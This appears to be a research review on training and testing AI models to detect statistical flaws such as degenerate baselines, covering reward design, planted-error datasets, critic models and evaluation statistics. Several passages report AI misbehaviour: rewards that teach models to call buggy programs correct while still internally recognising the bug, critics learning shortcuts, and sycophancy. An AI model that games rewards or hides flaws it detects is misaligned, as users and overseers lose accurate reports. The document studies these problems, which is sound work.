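Here z is the agent's p-value converted to a distance from zero on a standard bell curve, and z* is the stored p-value converted the same way. In one task about server response times, the right test gives p = 0.0184 (z* = 2.36), while a t-test gives p = 0.0712 (z = 1.80). An agent that ran the t-test would reach the wrong conclusion and still earn 0.9 × e^(−0.55) = 0.52. This partial credit gives the model a signal when it gets closer to the right answer, but it also rewards some wrong conclusions.

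Miao and colleagues tested the agents on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks with real data from economics, biology and medicine. The table shows the average success rate over three runs. A p-value counts as right if z is within 0.5 of z*.

| Model | Easy tasks: right conclusion | Easy tasks: right conclusion and p-value | Hard tasks: right conclusion | Hard tasks: right conclusion and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
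| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61% | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87% | 66% | 63% | 31% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |

Training therefore brought a 7-billion-parameter model roughly level with GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. On the hard tasks, the 7B model's success rate by the stricter measure was 14% after imitation alone, 25% after reinforcement learning alone, and 31% after both stages.

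Much of the gain came from the model finishing more of its analyses. In one run over all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29. Tasks with deliberately damaged data remained the hardest, with reported success rates of 12% before training and 23% after (11 and 21 of 91 tasks). One reason may be that only 60 of the training tasks contained deliberately planted missing or extreme values.

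The paper's opening example resembles a failure described earlier, where a model detects a problem but gives it too little weight. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme points in tumour data, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported an association that a rank-based test did not support.

Fisher-R1's reward doesn't catch inflated effect sizes or degenerate baselines. It doesn't score the effect size, so an agent could report a Cohen's d of 10 instead of 1 and still earn full marks if its p-value and conclusion were right. It also doesn't check whether the data are valid. If someone had invented the control group, the stored answer would still contain a p-value, and an agent that refused to calculate one would earn nothing. A developer could add a term for the effect size and include tasks where the right answer is that the data can't support a comparison.

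### How much statistics do models know?

A model can't learn to report a flaw it doesn't understand. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 404 questions covering 18 statistical topics. GPT-5.1 did best, at 68.6%. It answered 25 of 30 questions on descriptive statistics correctly, but only 6 of 11 on confidence intervals and 9 of 20 on tests of variance. Every model did worse when it had to select a statistical tool, set its parameters and interpret the output.

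These scores probably understate what the models know. Zhu and colleagues rewrote questions that two older models had answered correctly and, in most cases, kept a new version only if at least one of those models then failed it. Scores also depended heavily on the framework, the software that coordinates a model's steps. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 54% to 85% on the practical questions with a different framework. All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier.

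A developer should therefore test what a model knows before training it, because a model that can already state a rule needs practice noticing violations rather than more statistics lessons.

### Critics that learn from planted errors

A critic is a model trained to find faults in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did early work on critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to imitate human criticism of short summaries, and people found about 50% more flaws with a model's help. But the models were worse at explaining flaws than at telling that an answer was flawed, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as criticism.

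McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on code with planted bugs. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they used to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers estimated that matching this gain with a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in the initial training.

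A version of CriticGPT trained only on critiques of unaltered code, without the planted bugs, did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. This is good evidence that training on known errors helps, at least for code. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and its longer critiques caught more real problems but also reported more false ones.

Training on planted errors can also make a model worse at catching errors in unfamiliar material. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two critics with 4 billion parameters to notice when an answer misquotes a table or leaves out required values. One critic learned from another model's real mistakes, labelled by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Training raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 70% to 78%, and it improved on unfamiliar tables and on answers from other models. The other critic learned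 from mistakes inserted by simple rules. It improved on familiar material but did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on answers from a different type of model.

The two studies differ in many ways, but the quality of the planted errors may be one reason their results differ. CriticGPT's contractors wrote bugs to suit each program and tried to fool a critic, whereas a rule inserts the same few kinds of mistake everywhere. A training set for faulty baselines should therefore include real cases, such as the meta-analyses that used standard errors as standard deviations.

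Several recent reviewing models learn from human reviews instead. For *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and author replies from machine learning conferences. Their reward measures how closely a review resembles expert feedback, whether it has the right structure, and whether its citations are real. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards agreement with reviewers' scores and, in a later phase, review quality as rated by a model judge. A model could do well on these measures and still miss any faulty baseline that the human reviewers missed.

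### A training set for these faults

Suppose 64 students in each group took the reading test, with mean scores of 50 and 56 and a standard deviation of 6 in both groups. This sample size is enough for 80% power to detect a 3-point gain, so the analysis can serve as a sound original. Each of four edits to it produces a flawed version.

| Version | Edit | Cohen's d | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
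| Original | None | 1.0 | Accept the result |
| Constant control | Replace every baseline score with 50 | 1.4 | Withhold d and ask for the measured scores |
| Simulated control | Generate the baseline scores from a bell curve | About 1.0 | Report that nobody measured the baseline |
| Wrong denominator | Divide by the standard error of 0.75 | 8.0 | Correct d to 1.0 |
| Too few observations | Keep ten students per group | About 1.0 | Report the wide interval and low power |

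The simulated control needs the most care because d hardly differs between the flawed and sound versions. The flawed version's files must contain a clue, such as a script line that generates the scores, and the sound version needs a matching line that loads them from test records. Without a clue, a model can't tell the two versions apart, and rewarding it for objecting to one would teach it to accuse people at random.

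Models can plant errors in large numbers. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 9,154 errors for 623 papers, about 15 per paper, before filtering. Each training pair should include a written description of the flaw, as in the test by Ebadian and colleagues, so that a program or a model judge can check whether the assistant named the right problem.

The clean twin should get an edit too, such as a reworded sentence or a renamed column. Otherwise the model may learn to detect editing instead of flaws. The set also needs sound analyses that look suspicious, including a constant control that could have varied and a correctly tested comparison with a published average.

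Each case should then appear in four kinds of request (a review, an interpretation, a new analysis and a write-up), each from a user who is neutral, hopes for a large effect or hopes for none. The correct answer about the flaw stays the same in all 12 combinations. With 1,000 original analyses, four flawed versions of each and a clean twin for every flawed version, this gives 1,000 × 8 × 12 = 96,000 prompts. These come from only 1,000 independent analyses, so all versions of an analysis have to go into the same set, either training or test.

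The test set should also contain a type of flaw that the model never saw in training. A developer could train on three of the four flaws, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been held out once. If, for example, training on the other three makes a model better at catching simulated controls, it has learned something more general than a list of patterns. Yang and colleagues tested their critics on new tables and new models, which is useful but doesn't show whether the critics can catch new types of flaws.

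| Part of the design | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Training on planted flaws | Yes, for code and table reading, with mixed results |
| Rewarding correct statistical results automatically | Yes, for running hypothesis tests |
| Penalising a change of answer under pressure | Yes, for science questions with fixed answers |
| Holding out a whole type of flaw | Not in the training studies described here |
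| Adjusting for how rare flaws are in use | Not in these studies; the case for it below is arithmetic |
| Training on these four faults together | Not in these studies |

Supervised fine-tuning should probably come first, as it did for Fisher-R1, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model mentions the flaw in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸) will include one that mentions it. Including some obvious flaws would also help, since Zubeldia and colleagues found that almost every system detected more errors when the errors were more blatant.

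### How sure a model should be before it objects

A simple reward gives +1 for a correct flag, −c for a false alarm and 0 for silence. If the model thinks a flaw is present with probability q, flagging it earns q − (1 − q)c on average. This is better than silence when:

q > c / (1 + c)

The model should object when q exceeds 20% if c = 0.25, 50% if c = 1, and 75% if c = 3. A flag that names the wrong flaw should count as a false alarm, so that the model isn't rewarded for vague suspicion.

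*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the same rule for deciding whether to answer a question or say "I don't know". It lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its confidence matches its true chance of being right. A model that is 80% confident when it is right half the time will raise too many false alarms at c = 3.

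OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, also count the time a person spends checking a comment. If the penalty for that time is v, in the same units as the reward, the threshold rises to (v + c) / (1 + c). With c = 0.25 and v = 0.1, it goes from 20% to 28%. They chose to miss some bugs to raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. In use, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They also recommend separate models for reviewing people's work and for scoring answers during training, where false alarms matter less.

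*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows what happens when the rewards are set wrong. The models saw equal numbers of correct programs and buggy versions of them. A model could call a program correct and receive a reward b without any check. Or it could call the program buggy and supply an input to expose the bug, which earned r if the input worked. The important quantity is p × r / b, where p is the share of such inputs that worked before training.

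When this ratio was well below 1, training taught the models to call buggy programs correct. This didn't happen in any run with a ratio above 1. But at a ratio of 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, while at 2 they recognized about as many as before training.

The threshold rule gives a rough idea of why. The average reward is q × p × r for calling a program buggy and b for calling it correct, so "buggy" is the better answer when q exceeds b / (p × r). At a ratio of 3, that threshold is 33%. Half the programs had bugs, so a model that couldn't tell the difference would do best by calling them all buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov give a more detailed explanation, in which updates from the buggy programs also affect the model's answers on the correct ones.

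In a related logic task, models that had learned to give the false verdict still represented the true one internally, and a simple classifier could detect it. A badly chosen reward can therefore stop a model from reporting a flaw that it can still recognise.

A model may also flag too few faults if flags earn too little reward. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solves mathematics problems and judges its own solutions. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it marked 4% of its solutions as wrong, though 29% were wrong. Adding a reward for correct judgements raised the share it marked as wrong to 21%.

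### Half flawed in training, one in twenty in use

Developers often train critics on sets in which half the cases are flawed, as Yang and colleagues did, because this gives the model plenty of both flawed and sound examples. A model trained this way will overestimate the chance of a flaw if only 5% of users' analyses are flawed.

Suppose the evidence in an analysis makes the model 80% confident that the analysis is flawed. Because the training set was balanced, this means such evidence is four times as common in flawed analyses as in sound ones. In use, there are 19 sound analyses for every flawed one, so the odds of a flaw are 4 to 19, and the probability is 4 / 23 = 17%. Even with the lenient penalty of 0.25, the model should not flag the analysis.

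| Penalty c | Object above this probability | Equivalent belief after balanced training, if 5% are flawed in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 98% |

Training on a set where a realistic 5% of cases are flawed would remove the mismatch, but 10,000 cases would then include only 500 flawed ones. A developer can instead keep the balanced set and multiply the false-alarm penalty by 19. A penalty of 0.25 becomes 4.75, and 4.75 / 5.75 gives the 83% in the table.

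Both corrections assume that users' flawed analyses resemble the planted ones and that the developer knows how common flawed analyses are among users. That rate probably varies a lot between a student's first project and a finished clinical trial, but it matters much less when the evidence is conclusive. For example, a script that fills the baseline column with 50s shows that nobody measured those scores, however rare such scripts are.

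### Shortcuts and bad labels

A model may learn to recognise planted flaws by some accidental feature. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a small critic trained to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning. Within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts that also worked on pairs held out from training, so it scored well on those pairs but was useless for improving the generator. A high score on new examples produced the same way as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise the flaws themselves.

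McAleese and colleagues tested whether edits to code left obvious traces by training separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with it. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left few such traces. For data analyses, a developer could remove all the numbers and source information and train a small model on the remaining text. If the model can still identify the versions with a wrong denominator, their wording differs from that of the correct versions.

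Wrong labels are another danger. An estimated 14% of the pairs in the test by Ebadian and colleagues were not clearly valid, so a training set built similarly would need expert checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A few randomly mislabelled cases may do little harm. But if the generator labels every study with fewer than 30 people as underpowered, the model can earn rewards by counting people instead of calculating power.

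### Does a model that finds faults stop making them?

Finding faults and avoiding them are partly separate skills, so a model can find problems in its own work that it didn't avoid while writing. OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a further change.

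Training a model to answer correctly doesn't necessarily remove faults in how it reaches its answers either. Yang and colleagues compared a model before and after other researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on table questions. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 76%, but the share of responses that misquoted or omitted table values went from 18% to 19%.

Running a critic while the model works is more promising. Yang and colleagues trained a critic and had another model rewrite each passage the critic rejected. The share of that model's responses with such errors fell from 46% to 31% on one test, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 54%. The model itself had not changed, so its error rate would presumably return to its old level without the critic.

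*Critique-Coder* (2025) more directly rewards a model for correct judgements about code, to improve the code it writes. A developer could separately train an assistant to review data analyses and to produce them. In some tasks, the assistant would review a comparison with a simulated baseline. In others, it would receive the treatment scores without the control file and be asked for the effect of the course. It would earn the reward for reporting that the control scores are missing, and lose it for filling them in. A program can check for filled-in scores by comparing every baseline value in the analysis with the source files.

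## How to measure the ability reliably

No published test appears to score assistants separately on zero-variance controls, simulated baselines and underpowered comparisons. Developers who want those scores have to build their own test, and a poor design could rank an assistant that objects to everything above one that can tell good analyses from bad. The design below combines features that researchers have tried in other evaluations, but apparently never all together.

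### Five versions of every analysis

The tester starts with 200 sound analyses from different datasets, each with raw data, a script and a short draft of the results. Every original gives rise to three flawed versions and two sound ones, which makes 1,000 analyses. For a reading test with 64 students in each group, they could look like this:

| Version | What changes | What a reply must say to earn credit |
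|---|---|---|
| Constant control | Every baseline score becomes 50 | The baseline scores are identical, so they can't show how much students vary, and d has no meaning |
| Simulated control | The script draws the baseline scores from a bell curve | A script generated the baseline scores, so the comparison says nothing about the usual lessons |
| Underpowered comparison | Ten students per group remain, and the draft calls the effect established | With ten students per group, the estimate is too uncertain for that claim |
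| Clean twin | The columns get new names | Nothing is seriously wrong |
| Look-alike | Ten students per group remain, but the draft calls the study a pilot and stresses the wide interval | Nothing is seriously wrong |

The clean twins and look-alikes make it possible to measure the false alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. Look-alikes serve the same purpose here, because without them an assistant could score well by objecting to every small sample.

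Sound versions also show how much of an apparent improvement is only general distrust. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace discussions in which one source backed its figure with either valid or impossible statistics. They measured how far each model's estimate moved towards that source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). A checklist that named the exact statistical checks cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28. But it also cut reliance on the valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50, so nearly half of the improvement was general distrust. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models selective. That seems too strong for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the impossible statistics fell about twice as much as its reliance on the valid ones.

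### What counts as a catch

A reply gets credit only if it identifies the faulty element, describes its state and explains why that matters. "The baseline may be a concern" gets no credit. "All 64 baseline scores are 50" doesn't get credit either, because it gives the element and its state but leaves out the consequence.

This strictness is necessary because models asked to review something nearly always find something to say. When Pradhan and Goley asked for a statistical review of a single claim, all six models criticised every valid claim as well as every flawed one. Counting any criticism as a catch would therefore give a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Counting only replies that identified the specific flaw revealed large differences. Opus 4.5 always caught a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, where about 3.5 points would be normal. It caught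 a p-value too small for its permutation test only 15% of the time. (If there are only 1,000 ways to reshuffle the data, the p-value can't be below 0.001.)

Each reply to a flawed analysis then gets three separate scores, because an assistant can notice a flaw and still mislead the user:

| Score | Question for the marker |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Does the flaw appear anywhere in the reply or the visible working? |
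| Severity | Does the conclusion change as much as the flaw requires? |
| Telling the user | Would someone who reads only the finished text learn of the flaw? |

An assistant that writes "no variation in the baseline" in a code comment and then reports a very large effect passes only on noticing. One that drops the effect size from the draft without explanation passes on severity, but the user doesn't learn that the baseline scores are wrong.

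### Requests with and without a hint

Every analysis goes to the assistant in two separate sessions. The user asks whether the analysis is sound in one, and asks only for a results paragraph in the other. The sessions must be separate because the review request would alert the assistant to look for flaws when it writes the results paragraph.

The difference between the two hit rates helps distinguish an assistant that lacks the statistical knowledge from one that has it but doesn't use it unprompted. In a review, Opus 4.5 caught the impossible interval every time. When such an interval appeared in a discussion among four sources, the model questioned it in 15.4% of its reasoning traces and still endorsed the source in 65% of those. It questioned the interval and didn't endorse the source only about 5% of the time.

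Noticing is harder to compare across companies because some don't release their models' raw reasoning. Pradhan and Goley had to leave GPT-5.4 out of this part of their analysis for that reason. A tester can score noticing from the visible text, but should treat that score as a minimum.

### Comparing designs in both orders

Some users ask which of two designs is better, so a smaller part of the evaluation can show versions side by side. The assistant sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times. Ebadian and colleagues found that even when models solved a pair in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned at greater length when the sound design came second.

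The assistant should also be able to answer "no serious difference", and some pairs should consist of an original and its clean twin. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of model judges, reports that a forced choice between two answers can make answers of equal quality appear to differ.

The tester needs to decide how to score refusals before the first run. In the test by Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs in at least one order. It scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but 73.5% when refusals counted as errors. Opus 5 scored 77.9%, so which model ranks first depends on how refusals are scored.

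### Keeping the items private

A model that has seen the test items in training may remember the answers. Ebadian and colleagues published only a subset of their pairs, give the rest to researchers on request, and have not released the program that builds them. The published files contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets researchers detect whether the files have ended up in training data.

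A tester can check for leaks by scoring public and private items separately. If a new model does much better on the public ones and older models don't, it was probably trained on them. The datasets should be new too, or at least have altered numbers, since a model might have memorised the published result for a famous dataset.

### Sensitivity and caution

The hit rate and false alarm rate can be combined into a sensitivity index called d-prime (d′). The idea comes from signal detection theory, which treats an assistant as seeing some amount of evidence for a flaw and objecting when that amount passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies two formulas from this theory to language models:

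d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. With 90% hits and 10% false alarms, d′ = z(90%) − z(10%) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. The criterion c, which measures caution, is 0 in this case. A positive value means the assistant is reluctant to object.

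Both d′ and Cohen's d express the distance between two averages in units of spread. Cohen's d measures a gap in the study under review, such as the one between two groups of students, while d′ measures the gap between the evidence the assistant sees in flawed analyses and in sound ones. An assistant with a d′ of 2.56 could be reviewing a study with a d of 0.2.

Three assistants with practically the same d′ can be very different to work with:

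| Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Share of flags that are right, if 50% are flawed | Share of flags that are right, if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 31% | 2.55 | −0.78 | 76% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 32% |
| 69% | 2% | 2.55 | 0.78 | 97% | 64% |

The last column, the share of flags that are right, matters most to users. If 5% of 1,000 analyses are flawed, the middle assistant flags 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are right. Raising its hit rate to 100% would lift that share only to 34%, while cutting its false alarm rate to 2% would lift it to 70%. A report should therefore give the hit rate, the false alarm rate, and the share of flags that are right for several plausible rates of flawed analyses, with d′ as a supplement.

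The index also assumes that the evidence varies as much among flawed analyses as among sound ones. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. In the proposal test by Ho and colleagues, the strict request widened the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's two rates from 25 to 39 percentage points, which suggests that it helped, but d′, calculated with the formula above, fell from 1.3 to 1.0, which suggests the opposite.

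*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the index for unequal variation and a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, that needs no assumption about the shape of the evidence. To calculate the area, the tester asks the assistant to rate, after its ordinary reply, how likely a serious flaw is. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed analysis gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one.

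### How many items

Suppose one assistant catches 80% of constant controls and another catches 90%. For an 80% chance of a significant difference at the usual threshold, when each assistant sees different items, the number of flawed items per assistant is:

7.85 × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1] / 0.1² = 196

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The design therefore starts with 200 originals, which give 200 items for each type of flaw.

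Giving both assistants the same items usually reduces the number of items needed, because only the items on which their results differ affect the comparison. If 12% of the flaws are caught only by the better assistant and 2% only by the other, about 110 shared items are enough. At 15% and 5%, it takes about 155. Sharing items saves nothing if the assistants' successes are unrelated.

Testers should choose the number of sound analyses as carefully as the number of flawed ones. If an assistant raises 20 false alarms on 200 sound analyses, each paired with a flawed one, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 7% to 15%. If 5% of analyses are flawed and the hit rate is exactly 90%, the share of flags that are correct could be from 24% to 42%. A tester who wants to estimate that share precisely should add more sound analyses before adding flawed ones.

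Running the same item again adds much less information than running a new one. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. By the design effect formula, 30 runs of one item therefore count as only 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.744) = 1.3 independent items, and more runs would barely increase that number.

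Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate. The correlation between runs of the same item would differ for data analyses and for other settings of randomness, so a tester should run each item two or three times in a pilot to estimate it. Repeated runs are enough to measure how a model behaves on one fixed item.

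The same caution applies to the results of Pradhan and Goley. Their experiment has more than a million trials but only three scenarios, and Opus 4.5's rate of catching the impossible statistics in a review ranged from 15% to 100% across them.

The 600 flawed items are also not independent, because the three flawed versions of each original share its data and wording. If results on versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the 600 items give about as much information as 375 independent ones.

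Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a benchmark with 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. In comparisons between neighbouring models, the median correlation within a subject was 0.001, which still implies that a comparison needs nearly twice as many questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that standard corrections give intervals that are too narrow when there are few sources. If all the constant controls came from one dataset, nobody could tell whether a low score was due to the flaw or to the dataset.

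### Correcting for an imperfect model judge

With 1,000 analyses and two requests for each, people can't mark every reply, so a model judge does most of the marking. It should see a written description of the flaw that the assistant never sees, as in the tests by Ebadian and colleagues and by Balani and Panda. It will still make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of correct catches that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of failed ones that it rejects. (This sensitivity is a percentage and is not d′.)

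Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.8. If 50 of 100 replies truly name the flaw, the judge accepts 45 of them and wrongly accepts 10 of the others, so the observed rate is 55%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this with a classical formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

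= (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 50%

For strong assistants, the judge's errors lower the measured hit rate instead. A true hit rate of 90% would appear as 83%, and one of 80% as 76%. This reduces the gap from 10 points to 7, so telling the two assistants apart would take about 520 separate items for each assistant instead of about 200.

The formula removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimated from replies that people have also marked. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 replies, and experts mark a random 100 of them and find half correct. The interval given by Lee and colleagues would run from about 38% to 61%. The 100 expert marks alone would give 40% to 60%, so using the judge does not narrow the interval in this example.

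*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a test based on a judge's error rates has more power than human labels alone. When the true rate and the target are both near 50%, the square of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) must exceed 0.50, and for this judge it is 0.49.

Prediction-powered inference, a form of the statistical calibration described earlier for simulated participants, makes better use of the same marks. With it, the 100 expert marks would be as informative as about 180, and the interval would narrow to roughly 43% to 57%, according to a formula in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

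The judge's error rates should be estimated separately for each assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another on a set of biology questions. The judge's uncorrected marks showed it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The shared correction magnified the mistake because the judge was much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's. Experts should therefore mark a sample of each assistant's replies, with separate samples for flawed and sound analyses.

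A judge that agrees closely with experts still needs correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a common measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) still produced false differences between equal conditions about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. This can happen when the judge's rare mistakes all favour one side, such as the assistant that writes longer replies. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random, and adjusting the judge's instructions only on other data. Feng and colleagues also recommend choosing the judge on separate data.

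Asking the same judge repeatedly barely helps. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the paper's main test. The wording of the marking question matters more. Balani and Panda cite a study of 14 judges in which some gave inconsistent verdicts up to 66% of the time when asked the same question in positive and negative forms.

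### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws are good for comparing assistants because the tester knows where every flaw is and has a sound version of each analysis. They can't show how common such flaws are in real work. Ebadian and colleagues warn that accuracy on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence about harm in use. For some design choices, running both experiments may be the only way to learn which version is better. Testers can use a set of real cases to check whether scores on planted flaws carry over to real work.

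Published corrections are the easiest to collect. A correction often states the error and gives the right number, so the corrected paper can serve as the error-free version of the original. Meta-analyses that mistook standard errors for standard deviations are useful for testing whether a model catches inflated effect sizes, because the right values are still available in the original trials. Tests of newer models should use corrections published after the models' training data ends.

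Papers retracted for invented data could supply real examples of simulated baselines, but many may contain no visible trace of the invention, so experts should first check that the files hold some evidence of it. Corrections and retractions also cover only errors that somebody noticed, which may be easier to catch than the average error.

Even a small set of real cases can show that an assistant catches a smaller share of real errors than planted ones. If it catches 90% of planted wrong denominators but only 24 of 40 real ones, the 95% Wilson interval for the real rate runs from 45% to 74%, well below 90%. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single proportion and advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, for sets under 100 items because most kinds are too narrow.

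Logged sessions from users who have consented are the closest to normal use, but the tester has to remove personal and confidential data, and people who consent may differ from those who don't. If experts check only the sessions that the assistant flagged, they learn nothing about the flaws it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 analyses with 140 flags, they would learn only that 45 of the flags were right.

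Checking a random 100 of the other 860 sessions would probably turn up no flaws, since only 5 of the 860 have one. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the 860, or about 26 sessions, could then still be flawed, and the hit rate could be as low as 45 / 71 = 63%. Checking logs is therefore an efficient way to measure the share of flags that are right, but measuring the hit rate this way takes much more checking, so planted flaws work better for that.

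### When experts disagree about severity

The severity score needs a correct answer, and experts don't always agree on one. In the human check by Ebadian and colleagues, some reviewers accepted that an edit changed the method but thought its seriousness depended on assumptions not stated in the design. Only one person reviewed each pair, so the study couldn't measure how often two experts would disagree.

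Research on sycophancy has a similar problem. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. One test ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of its models and another ranks it as the least, because the tests measure different behaviours. Tests of "statistical rigour" could produce equally contradictory rankings if they don't define what they count.

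For the flaws this evaluation covers, the tester can partly determine how serious each one is by correcting it, rerunning the analysis and checking whether the conclusion changes. A flaw is serious if the effect disappears or can't be calculated, and minor if the only change is from one tiny p-value to another.

Where grading still requires judgement, at least two experts should rate each flaw before they see any assistant's reply, and the test item should state what the user wants to learn. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable their ratings are. If each expert calls 80% of flaws serious, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If the experts still disagree about a flaw after discussion, it should go in a separate group, where an assistant earns credit for explaining the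 trade-off.

### Degenerate baselines in the evaluation itself

An evaluation of assistants is also a comparison, so its baseline can fail in the same ways. Suppose a developer compares a new assistant with an older one that never flags anything, perhaps because its instructions allow only a results paragraph. The old assistant's hit rate can't rise above zero, so any new assistant that ever objects will look better.

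The choice of measure can also hide a useless baseline:

| Assistant | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy if 50% are flawed | Accuracy if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Always flags | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Flags 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 50% | 68% |
| Catches most flaws | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

On a realistic mix of analyses, the assistant that never flags has the highest accuracy.

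A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes the z in d′ infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard correction that adds half to each count and one to each total. If the numbers of flawed and sound analyses differ, this correction can make an assistant that never flags anything appear to have some skill. With 50 flawed and 950 sound analyses, its corrected rates are 0.5 / 51 and 0.5 / 951, and its d′ is 0.94. With 200 of each, both rates are 0.5 / 201 and d′ is correctly 0. Using equal numbers prevents this problem, and publishing the raw counts lets readers check.

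When the baseline is zero, as in Balani and Panda's experiment (0 out of 30), the comparison also needs a test that treats both groups' rates as uncertain. Fisher's exact test works when two assistants see different items, and McNemar's test works when they see the same ones.

A better baseline is the fixed script described earlier. A developer can compare the assistant with it on cases the script can't settle, such as legitimate constant controls and imported files of unknown origin, to see whether the assistant adds anything beyond a few lines of code.
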